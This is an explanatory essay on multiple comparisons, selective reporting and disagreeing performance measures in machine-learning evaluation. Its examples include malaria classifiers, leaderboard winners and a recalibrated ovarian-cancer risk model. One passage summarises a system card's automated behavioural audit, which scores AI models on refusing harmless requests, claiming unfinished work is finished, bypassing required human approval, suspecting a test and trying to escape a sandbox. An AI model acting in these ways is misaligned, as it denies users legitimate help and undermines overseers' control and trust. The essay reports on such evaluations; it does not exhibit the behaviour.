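# Judging a model on many performance measures: multiple comparisons and selective reporting

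## What it means to judge a model on twenty or more measures

The problem of multiple comparisons arises when someone runs many tests on the same data. Each test can mislead by chance, so running more tests makes it more likely that at least one will. Work by John Tukey, Henry Scheffé and others drew attention to the problem in the 1950s. A related problem is selective reporting, which means choosing what to publish based on the results. Both matter for machine learning because developers and researchers now score one model on dozens of measures at once. Some scores rise and others fall, and readers have to work out which changes are meaningful.

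Here, a model is a program that takes an input and returns an output. Williams (2026), in *A Review of and Best Practices for Comparing Machine Learning Models*, gives the example of a model that takes an image of a red blood cell and labels it "infected" or "not infected" with malaria parasites. A test set is a collection of inputs that the developer kept out of training and for which the evaluator has the right answers. A measure (many papers write "metric") is a rule that turns the model's outputs into one number, such as accuracy, the share of items the model gets right. A benchmark is a fixed set of test items together with a measure for scoring them. A battery is the whole set of measures or benchmarks on which someone judges a model.

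People often compare models badly even on a single measure. Williams reviewed five papers for a recent leading conference, and only one handled the comparison satisfactorily.

### The chance error in one score

Suppose a model labels 1,000 cells and gets 800 right. The figure of 80% is exactly true of those cells. But the evaluator wants to know how often the model would be right on cells in general, and treats the 1,000 as a random sample from a much larger supply. Another sample would have held a few more hard cases, or a few fewer. The gap between the score and the long-run accuracy is the sampling error, and its typical size is the standard error. For a share p of n independent items the formula is

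standard error = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.8 × 0.2/1,000) ≈ 0.013,

or about 1.3 percentage points. Since n sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many items. A 95% confidence interval reaches roughly two standard errors to either side of the score, here from 77.5% to 82.5%. The 95% describes the method: if evaluators drew many test sets and built an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true accuracy.

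The formula assumes that someone has counted the items correctly, which can be difficult. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, one language model released with two levels of safeguards, provides an example. (A system card is a developer's report on its tests of a new model.) On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a benchmark of 66 command-line tasks, Anthropic ran each model on every task ten or fifteen times and reported a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points. On Terminal-Bench-Science, with 70 tasks and about as many attempts, the standard error was 3.5 to 4.5 points. Anthropic explains that a given model solves two-thirds of the science tasks either at least 80% of the time or at most 20% of the time. Trying such a task again gives little new information, so most of the uncertainty comes from which tasks are in the set.

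The smaller figure is almost exactly what the square-root formula gives if each of the 660 to 990 attempts on Terminal-Bench 4.0 counts as a separate item. Counting them that way would be fair for predicting new attempts at the same 66 tasks. But the figure is probably too small for predicting performance on new tasks, unless those 66 are much more alike in difficulty than the science ones.

### Comparing two models

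Suppose a second model labels the same 1,000 cells and gets 820 right. To decide whether it is really better, an evaluator usually computes a p-value, the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the two models were equally accurate. If the models had labeled separate samples of cells, the standard error of the difference would be about 1.75 points, and a two-point gap would have a p-value of about 0.25.

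But they worked on the same cells, and Williams recommends using that fact. Comparing the models item by item removes the variation that comes from some cells being harder than others. McNemar's test does this for right-or-wrong answers. Say both models are right on 760 cells and both wrong on 140; these 900 cells cannot separate them. Of the remaining 100, the old model alone is right on 40 and the new one alone on 60. If the models were equally good, the 100 should split about evenly, like coin tosses. The test statistic is

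(|60 − 40| − 1)²/(60 + 40) = 3.61,

which corresponds to a p-value of about 0.057. Where a measure gives each item a graded loss (a penalty for error) instead of a right or wrong, the paired t-test does the same job: take the difference in loss on every item, and divide the average difference by its standard error.

By convention, researchers call a difference "statistically significant" when the p-value is below 0.05. The p-value here is just above that. The "− 1" in the formula is a small correction that some analysts leave out, and without it the p-value is about 0.046, which makes the new model significantly better. The models themselves haven't changed, so the two results should be read as nearly the same. The 0.05 threshold sets a long-run error rate. Someone who repeatedly compares equally good models, and declares a difference whenever p falls below 0.05, will get a false positive,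 meaning a declared difference that isn't real, about one time in twenty.

A small p-value also doesn't mean the difference is large. With a million cells, a gap of a tenth of a point could easily be statistically significant even if nobody in a clinic would notice it. This is a well-known criticism of significance testing, and Williams prefers Bayesian methods, which estimate the probability that one model is better and by how much. The rest of the argument mostly uses p-values because they make the problem of many measures easiest to see.

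### Many formulas or many benchmarks

An evaluator can reach twenty measures by applying twenty formulas to one set of predictions. From the same 1,000 labelled cells one can compute accuracy, precision (the share of flagged cells that really are infected), recall (the share of infected cells that the model flags), the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, and so on. If the model also gives probabilities, many more formulas become available. *The Lancet Digital Health* published a review of such formulas for medical prediction models, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025), which covers 32 measures, all for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome. They fall into five domains:

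- discrimination, or how well the model separates patients who have the condition from those who don't;
- calibration, or whether events given a probability of 30% happen about 30% of the time;
- overall performance;
- classification, after a cut-off has turned probabilities into yes or no;
- clinical utility, which takes into account what the mistakes cost.

The review ends by recommending far fewer as essential: one measure of discrimination, one of clinical utility, and two plots.

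Scores of this kind are strongly related because they all come from the same items. In *How to judge a competition*, Pavão ranked the final models of the AutoDL Challenge, a machine-learning contest, by a range of common measures on 66 datasets and mapped how far apart the rankings were. The F1 and Jaccard scores were very close together. For a yes-or-no task, they always rank models in the same order because the Jaccard score equals F1/(2 − F1), so reporting both adds no information. Balanced accuracy, which gives each class equal weight, fell between accuracy and the area under the ROC curve, a measure of discrimination, on the map. Measures based on the size of the errors were clearly separate from the others.

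The other route is to run the model on many benchmarks, each with its own items. Anthropic's summary table of capabilities for the 5.1 model has 14 rows, covering software engineering, office work, visual puzzles and other fields. The new model has the best score in nine of them. Its predecessor leads in two, another Claude model in two, and a model from OpenAI in one. Scores on different benchmarks are related too, since a generally stronger model tends to do better everywhere, but the luck of the draw on one set of items has no bearing on the luck in another. (Two of the 14 rows are an exception. They use the same 2,500 exam questions, with and without tools.)

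This difference affects how strongly agreement among the measures supports the new model. If ten formulas applied to the same predictions all favour it, they may all reflect a single lucky sample. Agreement across ten separate benchmarks is much better evidence, but ten benchmarks also give the model ten separate chances to get an impressive score by luck.

The largest battery in Anthropic's card is an automated behavioural audit, and it is a mixture. One AI model, the investigator, probes the model under study in simulated situations, and another acts as judge and grades what happened. Anthropic ran about 4,100 such sessions per model, built from about 2,100 scenario descriptions. The judge grades every transcript on every behaviour that could apply, so a conversation about personal finances also gets a grade for political propaganda. Anthropic speaks of "several dozen" dimensions. Counting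 the entries in its lists gives 60:

| Group of behaviours | Measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Overall misalignment and help with misuse | 20 | Willing cooperation with fraud |
| Inappropriate lack of cooperation | 3 | Refusing harmless requests |
| Misleading users | 8 | Claiming that unfinished work is finished |
| Concerning acts on the model's own initiative | 10 | Bypassing a required human approval |
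| Behaviour bearing on the reliability of the tests | 6 | Speculating that it is in a test |
| Character | 10 | Warmth |
| Out-of-scope hacking and related behaviour | 3 | Trying to escape a sandbox |

A separate part of the card adds seven entries on the model's apparent welfare. The 60 measures cover very different things, as benchmarks do, but they are all scored from the same transcripts, much as different formulas can be computed from the same predictions. The same judge, the earlier model Claude Mythos 5, also scores them all. If that judge is too lenient towards some style of answer, many of the 60 scores will shift together, and the error won't show up in their standard errors.

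Anthropic has used this kind of battery more than once. Its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced a successor in November, and the successor's card also includes an automated behavioural audit.

### Why evaluators want so many

A single measure can hide a failure that matters. If only 50 of the 1,000 cells are infected, a model that labels every cell healthy has an accuracy of 95% but a recall of zero, because it finds none of the infected cells. Pavão makes this point about data in which one class is rare, and adds that an organiser may also care about fairness, privacy, interpretability, and how much time and memory the model needs.

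The same system card has a less obvious example from coding tests. The new model's overall score on the FrontierCode benchmark fell when Anthropic let it work harder, even though the share of correctness checks it passed kept rising. It lost marks for also making small changes, such as adding a comment, in files unrelated to the task. Anyone who saw only the overall score would have concluded that more effort made the model a worse programmer.

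The case for keeping separate measures is even stronger for safety. The audit covers both a model's willingness to help with biological weapons and its warmth, and nobody would want those two averaged together. So we can't solve the problem of having too many measures simply by keeping one and dropping the rest.

### What goes wrong

When a model is compared with others on many measures, some differences are likely to look real by chance. In discussing the audit, Anthropic compares the new model mainly with three earlier ones, and 60 measures against three models make 180 comparisons. If all four models behaved identically, testing each comparison at the 5% level would still produce about nine statistically significant differences on average. This is a reason to be wary of any single finding that only just passes, but not to dismiss the audit's findings as noise, because the models surely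 do differ in places and 4,100 sessions are enough to detect fairly small differences.

Measures can also disagree in ways that a larger test set would not resolve. Anthropic asked its models closed-book factual questions and sorted the replies into correct answers, incorrect answers and abstentions. The new model abstains less often than Claude Mythos 5, so it does better on the number of correct answers but worse on the number of errors. If errors are subtracted from correct answers, Claude Mythos 5 is slightly ahead, by less than the margin of error. The right measure depends on how much a wrong answer harms the person who asked, which statistics cannot determine.

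Finally, whoever writes up a battery decides which results go into the summary and which go unmentioned. Anthropic gave an earlier model access to much of its internal discussion and had it review a draft of the card's alignment section. The review described the draft as accurate and unusually candid, but had reservations about "selection rather than accuracy". One was that the draft omitted a borderline result on sensitive content. Anthropic replied that it had left the result out because it was within the noise. That rule is sensible if it applies to every result, but the card discusses other differences that are within the noise, including the one on factual questions. That difference is unfavourable to the new model, so including it hardly suggests that Anthropic was hiding bad news, but it does show how much is left to judgement, even in a document of more than 200 pages.

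The same freedom applies to deciding what the scores show. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, a commentary on the successor's card, Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the new model had not crossed the company's second threshold for biological risk. But the scores had risen, and Mowshowitz complained that readers needed to know what higher score would have crossed it.

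## How often chance alone produces a winning measure

Suppose a developer has two models that are equally good at everything, and scores both on 20 benchmarks, each with its own items. On each benchmark the developer tests the difference at the 5% level. A single test has a 95% chance of correctly finding no difference. Since the tests are independent, the chance that all 20 find no difference is 0.95 multiplied by itself 20 times, which is about 0.36. Therefore

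chance of at least one false positive = 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

The family-wise error rate is the chance of at least one false positive in a family, the set of tests that together support one claim. *Why, When and How to Adjust Your P Values?* (Jafari and Ansari-Pour, 2018) calculates this rate for 20 genes compared between patients and controls, and also for 100 tests, where it is 0.994.

Half of these false positives favour the old model, so they are of little use to a developer launching the new one. A single test has a 2.5% chance of wrongly favouring the new model, so the chance of at least one such result in 20 tests is 1 − 0.975²⁰, or about 40%. The FDA's guidance for drug companies, *Multiple Endpoints in Clinical Trials* (2022), also counts only false positives that favour the new drug, because the regulator mainly wants to avoid approving drugs that don't work. It gives a chance of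 about 22% for a trial with ten independent endpoints (outcomes the trial measures).

So an update that improves nothing has a 40% chance of showing at least one statistically significant improvement. One significant win out of 20 is therefore very weak evidence that the new model is better, though several wins are much stronger evidence. If the tests really are independent and the two models are equally good, the new one will have three or more significant wins only about 1% of the time.

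### How much luck the best score contains

The likely error in the best score can also be calculated. Suppose a model has a true accuracy of 80% on each of K benchmarks, and each benchmark has 1,000 items. Each score then has a standard error of about 1.3 points. The probability that all K chance errors stay below x standard errors is Φ(x)^K, where Φ(x) is the share of a bell curve that lies below x. For K = 20, the best score is at least 1.8 standard errors too high about half the time. The average excess is slightly larger, at 1.87 standard errors.

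| Independent tests or scores | At least one false positive | At least one favouring the new model | Average excess of the best score, in standard errors | The same in points, for 1,000 items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 2.5% | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 23% | 12% | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 10 | 40% | 22% | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| 20 | 64% | 40% | 1.9 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 99.4% | 92% | 2.5 | 3.2 |

A developer who quotes the best of 20 scores will on average report 82.4% for a model whose accuracy is 80%. Picking the best result also inflates leads over another model. In the earlier blood-cell example, the new model led by two points, with a standard error of about one point when the two are compared cell by cell. If the models were equally good and the developer picked the widest lead from 20 such tests, that lead would average 1.9 points. A two-point lead is borderline evidence when it's the only one tested, but close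 to what luck alone would produce when it's the best of 20.

Going from 20 to 100 scores raises the excess by only about a third. The number of test items matters more, because the excess shrinks along with the standard error. Adding items doesn't change the 64% chance of at least one false positive, because a 5% test has the same false-positive rate at any sample size. It does make the false positives smaller in points, so fewer people would care about them.

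### When the measures are related

Few batteries consist of 20 unrelated measures. Twenty formulas applied to the same predictions share the luck of one sample, and the FDA notes that correlated endpoints can inflate the error rate by less than independent ones. A simple model shows by how much. Give every pair of scores the same correlation r, and split each score's error into a part that all the scores share and a part of its own:

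error = √r × (shared luck) + √(1 − r) × (own luck).

The shared part moves every score equally, so it adds nothing to the average excess of the best score. That excess comes only from the own part, which is √(1 − r) times as large as the full error, so the excess shrinks by the same factor. With r = 0.8 the factor is about 0.45, and the best of 20 scores exceeds the truth by about 0.8 standard errors on average, or 1.1 points on the 1,000-item test. When r = 1 the excess disappears, because all 20 scores have the same error.

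Møllersen and Holsbø (2023), in *Accounting for multiplicity in machine learning benchmark performance*, simulated 1,000 classifiers (models that sort items into classes), each with a true accuracy of 90%, on a shared test of 3,000 items. When the classifiers' errors were independent, the best score was on average 1.73 points above the true accuracy. When they set the correlation between classifiers to 0.36, a value they derived from how often leading image classifiers agree, the excess fell to 1.40 points, close to the 1.38 given by the formula.

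Correlation between measures also lowers the chance of getting at least one false win. For 20 measures with r = 0.8, the chance of at least one significant result in the new model's favour drops from 40% to about 11%. Each test still has a 2.5% chance of a false win, so the average stays at half a win per battery, but the wins cluster. A battery with any false wins has four or five on average, and the chance of three or more in a battery rises from about 1% to about 5%. Agreement among related measures is therefore weaker evidence than agreement among independent ones.

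In real batteries, some pairs of measures are nearly duplicates and others are only loosely correlated, so a battery of 20 may behave more like one of five or six. That is still enough to allow selecting a favorable measure, and it doesn't reduce the luck that all the measures share.

### Choices that multiply the comparisons

K in these calculations is rarely the number of measures in the final table. Suppose an evaluator uses two benchmarks, tries three wordings of the prompt, runs four random seeds (the numbers that start the random steps in training or in sampling answers) and breaks the results down by five patient groups. The evaluator has then made 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 = 120 comparisons. If they were independent, the chance of at least one false win would be 95%. Many are closely related, so the true chance is lower, but a reader who sees two benchmarks won't think of 120 comparisons. Drug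 trials have the same problem. The FDA warns that a single outcome can produce many tests if a company looks at several doses, time points or subgroups and counts success on any of them. Developers can also test several private variants of a model and publish only one, a practice covered in a later section.

Even the choice of statistical test adds to the number of comparisons. Jafrasteh, Adeli and colleagues studied this for cross-validation, a method often needed for small medical datasets, in *Statistical Variability in Comparing Accuracy of Neuroimaging Based Classification Models*. In cross-validation, the researcher splits the data into folds, trains the model on all but one, tests it on the one left out, and repeats this until each fold has been used for testing. Some researchers then reshuffle the data and repeat the procedure.

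Jafrasteh and colleagues trained one simple classifier and made two versions of it, one by adding a random vector to its coefficients and the other by subtracting the same vector, so that neither had a built-in advantage. They compared the versions with a paired t-test on brain scans from a large study of children. Repeating the cross-validation ten times instead of once raised the share of significant results by 49 percentage points on average. The repeats reuse the same children, but the t-test assumes they are independent. A corrected version of the test reduced this effect but did not eliminate it.

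Jafrasteh and colleagues also compared five ordinary classifiers in all ten possible pairs. They had 100 ways of comparing each pair, from four statistical tests and 25 cross-validation set-ups. In the same children's data, every pair differed significantly in at least one of these comparisons, and none did in all 100. Some of the differences are surely real, since one classifier was at least seven points behind the rest. But on a set of Alzheimer's scans, where all five were within two points, some set-ups still gave significant differences, so someone determined to find a winner could have done so by choosing one of those set-ups.

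### Forking paths

Most researchers would deny having searched through 100 set-ups, and Gelman and Loken (2013), in *The garden of forking paths*, doubt that "fishing", or running many tests and reporting the best one, is common. They think researchers more often do one reasonable analysis, but would have done a different, equally reasonable one if the data had come out differently. These researchers see no problem of multiple comparisons because they ran only one test, but the false-positive rate can be as high as with fishing.

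This could happen with the malaria model. The evaluator sees that recall has gone up, reasons that recall is what matters in screening because a missed infection can kill, and so tests and reports the difference in recall. If precision had gone up instead, the evaluator might have reasoned that false alarms waste scarce drugs, and tested that. Both arguments are good. But if the evaluator always tests whichever measure looks better, the chance of a false win is the same as if they had tested both, which is about 5% instead of 2.5% for two unrelated measures. With 20 such measures and a good argument for each, the chance is again 40%.

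One of Gelman and Loken's examples resembles an evaluator removing faulty items from a benchmark after seeing the scores. A study of young men claimed that arm size was linked to views on redistributing wealth, in a way that depended on social class. With the full set of survey questions, the result wasn't significant for the American participants. It became significant when the researchers dropped two questions they judged unreliable in the United States. The questions may well have been poor, and the evaluator may be right about the benchmark items too. But both decisions came after the data, so nobody can be sure that the same items would have been dropped if the original result had been welcome.

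A p-value depends on what researchers would have done with data they never saw, because it gives the probability of a result at least this extreme in imagined repetitions of the study. Gelman and Loken give this as their reason for criticising researchers over such hypothetical choices, though they admit that doing so is somewhat paradoxical. They add that forking paths do little harm when real differences are large, samples are big and measurement is accurate. A choice between recall and precision doesn't explain a 15-point lead over a rival model. The danger is greatest for gains of a point or two, which many announcements report.

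### The highest published score

The same applies to testing many models on one measure. Researchers usually take "the state of the art" on a benchmark to be the highest score anyone has reported, which is the largest of many noisy numbers. In an extreme example from Møllersen and Holsbø, 1,000 classifiers each guess 20 coin flips, and there is an 18% chance that at least one gets 18 or more right. That classifier's published accuracy would be at least 90%, although every classifier's expected accuracy on this task is 50%.

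Inflated top scores also make real progress harder to see. In the simulation with 1,000 independent classifiers, each with a true accuracy of 90%, the average top score is 91.7%. Møllersen and Holsbø add a new classifier with a true accuracy of 91.05%, an improvement that researchers would normally call significant. It has only about a 10% chance of reaching 91.7%.

Real contestants are neither independent nor equally good, and both facts reduce the bias. When Møllersen and Holsbø spread the true accuracies evenly between 87.5% and 90% and kept the correlation, the excess fell from 1.73 points to 1.01. They then estimated it for three contests on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions:

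- In a contest on predicting obesity risk, with 3,498 teams and a test of 13,840 items, the winner scored 91.16%. They put the true best accuracy at about 90.6%. That is a small correction, but about a third of the teams had scored above the new figure.
- In a contest on detecting melanoma, fewer than 2% of the images showed one, so scores were much noisier. The winner's area under the ROC curve was 0.949, and the corrected value was about 0.90. This is probably too harsh, because the calculation treated the teams' models as independent.
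- In a contest on diseases of cassava plants, the winner was so far ahead that no other team fell within its confidence interval. The method made no correction.

The cassava result is reassuring, since a method that marked down every winner would be of little use.

The best estimates for language models come from Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*. For each of 14 public leaderboards, they repeatedly drew a random subset of the benchmark's tasks, ranked the models again, and recorded how far the winner's score on the subset exceeded its score on the full benchmark. The average excess, rescaled for the smaller number of tasks, estimates how much of the top score is due to luck. It ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points. The two largest values came from benchmarks with 50 tasks, and the smallest from one with 988.

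On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks, two of 173 models shared the lead at 79.2% in February 2026. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck accounted for 0.9 points of this, or about half a standard error. If all 173 models were equally good and their results were independent, the top score would be about 2.7 standard errors too high. The smaller estimate is plausible because the models tend to succeed on the same tasks and most of them are weaker than the leaders.

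They also point out that the record rose 13 times during 2025, and that seven of those gains were smaller than 0.9 points. This is less serious than it sounds, because the previous record was also a top score with luck of its own, so some of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. Their analysis of which ranks each model could plausibly hold is more telling, because it left 13 models in a leading group that could not be put in a firm order with 500 tasks.

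Xu and colleagues tested their correction by splitting each benchmark in half, choosing the winner on one half and scoring it on the other. The winner's score fell by 2.38 points on average across the benchmarks, and the correction reduced this gap to 0.73 points. Luck has a larger effect here than on the full benchmarks because each half has fewer tasks. In a simulation where one model was truly ten points ahead, luck added almost nothing to the winner's score, but the correction still subtracted about 0.2 points. The correction also accounts only for luck in which tasks the benchmark includes, not other kinds, such as the luck of a single run.

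### A best-of-many score against a single baseline

The bias does the most harm when a researcher can choose among many scores for one system but has only one for the other. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026), in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*, found such a case in research on the internal representations of speech models. In 15 languages, they measured how closely a model's representation of vowels matches the vowels' acoustic arrangement, which phoneticians can obtain directly from recordings. A perfect match scores 1. A large speech model has up to 25 layers, each with its own score, while the baseline, a set of simple features computed from the sound spectrum, has only one score. A researcher who reports each system's best score is therefore comparing the highest of up to 25 scores with a single score.

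The speech models' typical lead over the baselines was 0.056. Khaous and Wisniewski estimate that about 0.026 of it, or 46%, came from choosing the layer. When they compared layers at the same relative depth in every model, the speech models were still ahead.

In a second test, on computer-generated images, the choice of layer determined whether a trained vision model called ResNet-50 beat the raw pixels. The model scored 0.73 at its best layer and 0.61 at a fixed relative depth, against 0.69 for the pixels. Luck may not explain the whole drop, because some layers may suit the task better, and fixing the depth gives up that advantage too.

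In the speech study, the choice of vowel categories caused more variation than the choice of layer. The data contain 28 English vowel categories, and an analyst has to decide which ones to include. Khaous and Wisniewski drew sets of five at random and compared one speech model with one baseline on each. The leads from two such sets differed by 0.146 on average, while the lead they were trying to measure was about 0.055. With sets of 20, the leads varied about a sixth as much.

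## Why measures of the same predictions disagree

Measures of the same predictions can also conflict when chance plays no part, because they reward different things. In *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, a preprint of the *Lancet Digital Health* review, Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024) scored one medical model on all 32 measures, corrected its probabilities, and scored it on all 32 again.

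### Twenty measures improve and eight get worse

The ADNEX model estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Its developers built it from data on 5,909 patients. The test group was a later set of 894 women due for surgery, of whom 434 (49%) had cancer. Surgeons can use the estimate to choose between conservative and more extensive ("advanced") surgery, and advanced surgery is commonly recommended when the probability is at least 10%.

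The estimates were too low for these women. The 894 probabilities add up to about 353 expected cancers, 81 fewer than there were. Van Calster and colleagues therefore recalibrated the model by adjusting its probabilities with a simple formula to match the observed rates. The table shows 16 of the 32 measures. The classification measures and net benefit are calculated at the 10% cut-off.

| Measure | Domain | Original | Recalibrated | Result |
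|---|---|---|---|---|
| Area under the ROC curve | Discrimination | 0.911 | 0.911 | Same |
| Area under the precision-recall curve | Discrimination | 0.895 | 0.895 | Same |
| Observed cancers divided by predicted cancers | Calibration | 1.228 | 1.000 | Better |
| Expected calibration error (average gap between estimated and observed risk) | Calibration | 0.091 | 0.017 | Better |
| Brier score (average squared gap between the probability and the outcome, 1 or 0) | Overall | 0.133 | 0.118 | Better |
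| Log loss | Overall | 370 | 337 | Better |
| Accuracy | Classification | 0.794 | 0.691 | Worse |
| Balanced accuracy | Classification | 0.799 | 0.700 | Worse |
| F1 | Classification | 0.818 | 0.756 | Worse |
| Matthews correlation coefficient | Classification | 0.625 | 0.480 | Worse |
| Sensitivity, or recall | Classification | 0.954 | 0.984 | Better |
| Specificity (share of benign tumours below the cut-off) | Classification | 0.643 | 0.415 | Worse |
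| Precision | Classification | 0.716 | 0.614 | Worse |
| Negative predictive value (share of women below the cut-off who have no cancer) | Classification | 0.937 | 0.965 | Better |
| Net benefit | Clinical utility | 0.443 | 0.444 | Barely better |
| Expected cost | Clinical utility | 0.355 | 0.355 | Same |

(The preprint prints the second log loss as 377. But log loss is the log-likelihood with its sign reversed, and the preprint gives the log-likelihood as −337, so 377 is almost certainly a misprint.)

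After recalibration, 20 of the 32 measures improve (two of them barely), 8 get worse and 4 stay the same. Using only correct figures, an advocate of the recalibrated model could report the Brier score, the calibration error and a sensitivity of 98%, while a critic could report accuracy, F1, the Matthews coefficient and a 23-point drop in specificity. The 95% confidence intervals for accuracy do not overlap (0.768 to 0.819 before recalibration, 0.661 to 0.723 after), so noise does not explain the disagreement.

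Counting how many measures improved doesn't help much either. Van Calster and colleagues fitted the correction to the same 894 women they evaluated it on, which guaranteed eight of the 20 improvements. The fitting method forces three of the calibration measures to their ideal values and maximises the likelihood, from which five of the overall measures are calculated. The eight measures that got worse also include duplicates, since the Youden index is twice the balanced accuracy minus one.

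### How one correction moves the measures apart

The recalibration formula works on log-odds:

new log-odds = a + b × old log-odds,

where a and b are numbers fitted to the data. Here b was 0.934, close enough to 1 that the correction mostly adds a constant. If b is set to exactly 1, the constant is 0.81, which multiplies every woman's odds of cancer by e^0.81, or about 2.25. An estimate of 10% (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 20% (odds of 1 to 4), and an estimate of a little under 5% becomes 10%.

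Every estimate goes up, but the women stay in the same order. The area under the ROC curve is the probability that a randomly chosen woman with cancer has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen woman without it. It depends only on the order, so it stays at exactly 0.911.

The cut-off, however, stays at 10%. Women whom the original model put between roughly 5% and 10% are now above it, and the recommendation for them changes to advanced surgery. The published sensitivity and specificity imply these counts:

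| | Original | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers above the cut-off | 414 | 427 |
| Cancers below the cut-off (missed) | 20 | 7 |
| Benign tumours above the cut-off (false alarms) | 164 | 269 |
| Benign tumours below the cut-off | 296 | 191 |

So 118 women crossed the cut-off, 13 with cancer and 105 without. This added 13 correct classifications and removed 105, a net loss of 92 out of 894, so accuracy fell by 10.3 percentage points. Keeping the original probabilities and lowering the cut-off to about 5% would have reduced accuracy by almost the same amount. The drop therefore reflects where the cut-off falls among the patients and is not evidence that the probabilities got worse.

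The five domains give different answers because they depend on different features of the estimates. Discrimination measures use only the order of the estimates, calibration measures depend on their size, and overall measures such as the Brier score respond to both. Measures of classification and clinical utility depend only on which side of a cut-off each patient's estimate falls. An evaluator who knows what has changed in a model can often predict which scores will change.

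*Multidimensional neuropsychological heterogeneity in obstructive sleep apnea* contains a more extreme case. The researchers tested a model for depressive symptoms on 135 patients with sleep apnoea, about two-thirds of whom had such symptoms. Correcting the overall level of the probabilities greatly improved the Brier score, from 0.356 to 0.173, and left the area under the ROC curve at 0.809. But the researchers kept the old cut-off of 11.7%, and every patient was now above it, so it no longer separated patients with symptoms from those without. Sensitivity rose from 84% to 100% and specificity fell from 50% to zero.

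### Net benefit

Whether finding 13 more cancers is worth 105 more false alarms depends on how bad a missed cancer is compared with a false alarm. Few surgeons would call them about equally bad, but both accuracy and balanced accuracy treat them that way here. Accuracy gives them equal weight, and balanced accuracy counts a missed cancer as 1.06 times as bad as a false alarm, because nearly half the women had cancer.

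Anyone who recommends advanced surgery at 10% has already given a different answer. Let B be the benefit of advanced surgery to a woman with cancer, and H its harm to a woman without. For a woman whose probability of cancer is p, the expected gain from operating is p × B and the expected loss is (1 − p) × H. The two are equal at the cut-off t, so

H/B = t/(1 − t) = 0.1/0.9 = 1/9.

A 10% cut-off thus makes sense only if missing a cancer is nine times as bad as operating too extensively on a benign tumour. Net benefit uses this ratio to subtract false alarms from cancers found:

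net benefit = (true positives)/N − (false positives)/N × t/(1 − t).

The net benefit is 414/894 − (164/894) × (1/9) = 0.443 for the original model and 427/894 − (269/894) × (1/9) = 0.444 for the recalibrated one. The recalibrated model's 105 extra false alarms count as much as 11.7 missed cancers, slightly less than the 13 extra cancers it found.

The gain is 1.3 cancers among 894 women, with a standard error of nearly four, so the data can't show that the new decisions are better. If a missed cancer were eight times as bad instead of nine, the same swap would be a very slight loss. A fair summary is that recalibration clearly improved the probabilities but left the value of the decisions at this cut-off about the same. A reader wouldn't learn this from either the advocate's table or the critic's.

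Net benefit is more informative when compared with simple policies that need no model. Giving all 894 women advanced surgery has a net benefit of 0.428, and giving it to none has a net benefit of zero. The original model beats surgery for all by the equivalent of 13 cancers found, and the recalibrated model beats it by about 14. Net benefit should be compared only within one group of patients, because it can never be higher than the share who have the disease. *ADNEX risk prediction model for diagnosis of ovarian cancer*, a meta-analysis, found an average of only 0.28 across studies of surgical patients, but the model could be just as useful in those hospitals as in this one. The meta-analysis put the probability that the model would be useful in a new centre at 91% to 95%, depending on whether doctors included a blood test.

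Net benefit depends on a ratio that someone has to choose, which is the obvious objection to it. Clinicians from several countries suggested cut-offs for ADNEX from 5% to 40%, which imply that a missed cancer is from 19 times to 1.5 times as bad as a false alarm. Van Calster and colleagues address this by plotting net benefit against the cut-off, and the original ADNEX beat both simple policies across the whole range. Using accuracy instead doesn't avoid the choice, because accuracy also fixes a ratio, one outside the range the clinicians gave.

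Expected cost also weighs the two mistakes, but the evaluator can pick whichever cut-off gives the lowest value. That cut-off was 6% for the original model and 15% for the recalibrated one. Both select the same women, so the score did not change. Expected cost therefore shows how well the model could do with an ideal cut-off, whereas net benefit shows how well it does with the cut-off doctors use. Picking the cut-off after seeing the outcomes also makes expected cost somewhat optimistic, for the same reason that the best of many scores is optimistic.

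### Proper and improper measures

Recalibration made the probabilities more realistic, yet it worsened the scores on eight measures. Statisticians call a measure improper if a wrong set of probabilities can score better on average than the true ones, and proper if none can. A proper measure is strictly proper if only the true probabilities achieve the best average score, and semi-proper if some wrong ones can tie with them.

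The Brier score is strictly proper, which a little algebra confirms. Suppose a woman's true risk is q and the model's estimate is p. Her expected score is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

Only the first term depends on the estimate p, and it is smallest when p equals the true risk q. The mean absolute prediction error lacks this property because it uses the plain gap between probability and outcome instead of the squared gap. Its expected value is q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For a woman with a true risk of 30%, an estimate of 30% gives an expected error of 0.42, while an estimate of zero gives 0.30. A model can therefore score better on this measure by understating her risk.

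Accuracy at a 10% cut-off has the same defect. If a woman's true risk is 20%, a model that gives her the correct probability puts her in the high-risk group, which counts as a mistake 80% of the time. A model that wrongly gives her 5% puts her in the low-risk group and is counted as right 80% of the time. Wrong probabilities can beat the true ones on accuracy at any cut-off except 50%, which suits cases where both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

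Van Calster and colleagues measured the effect in a simulation with known true probabilities. They generated 2,000 datasets of 1,000 patients each, in which about 30% had the disease, and compared the true model with ten distorted versions at a cut-off of 10%. Seven of the ten had higher accuracy than the true model, and five had a higher F1. The most accurate version, at 0.737 against 0.408 for the true model, cut every risk below 50% to a tenth of its true value. It would give a patient with a 45% risk a predicted risk of 4.5%, so the patient would go untreated. This version had a net benefit of 0.096, which was lower than both the true model's 0.231 and the roughly 0.227 from treating everyone without a model.

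Semi-proper measures are safer but can miss serious faults. If someone divided all of ADNEX's probabilities by 100, no woman would reach the cut-off, but the area under the ROC curve would still be 0.911. Net benefit would reveal that error, but not a distortion that leaves each patient on the same side of the cut-off. In the simulation, one distorted version of the true model had the same net benefit as the original but a Brier score two and a half times as high.

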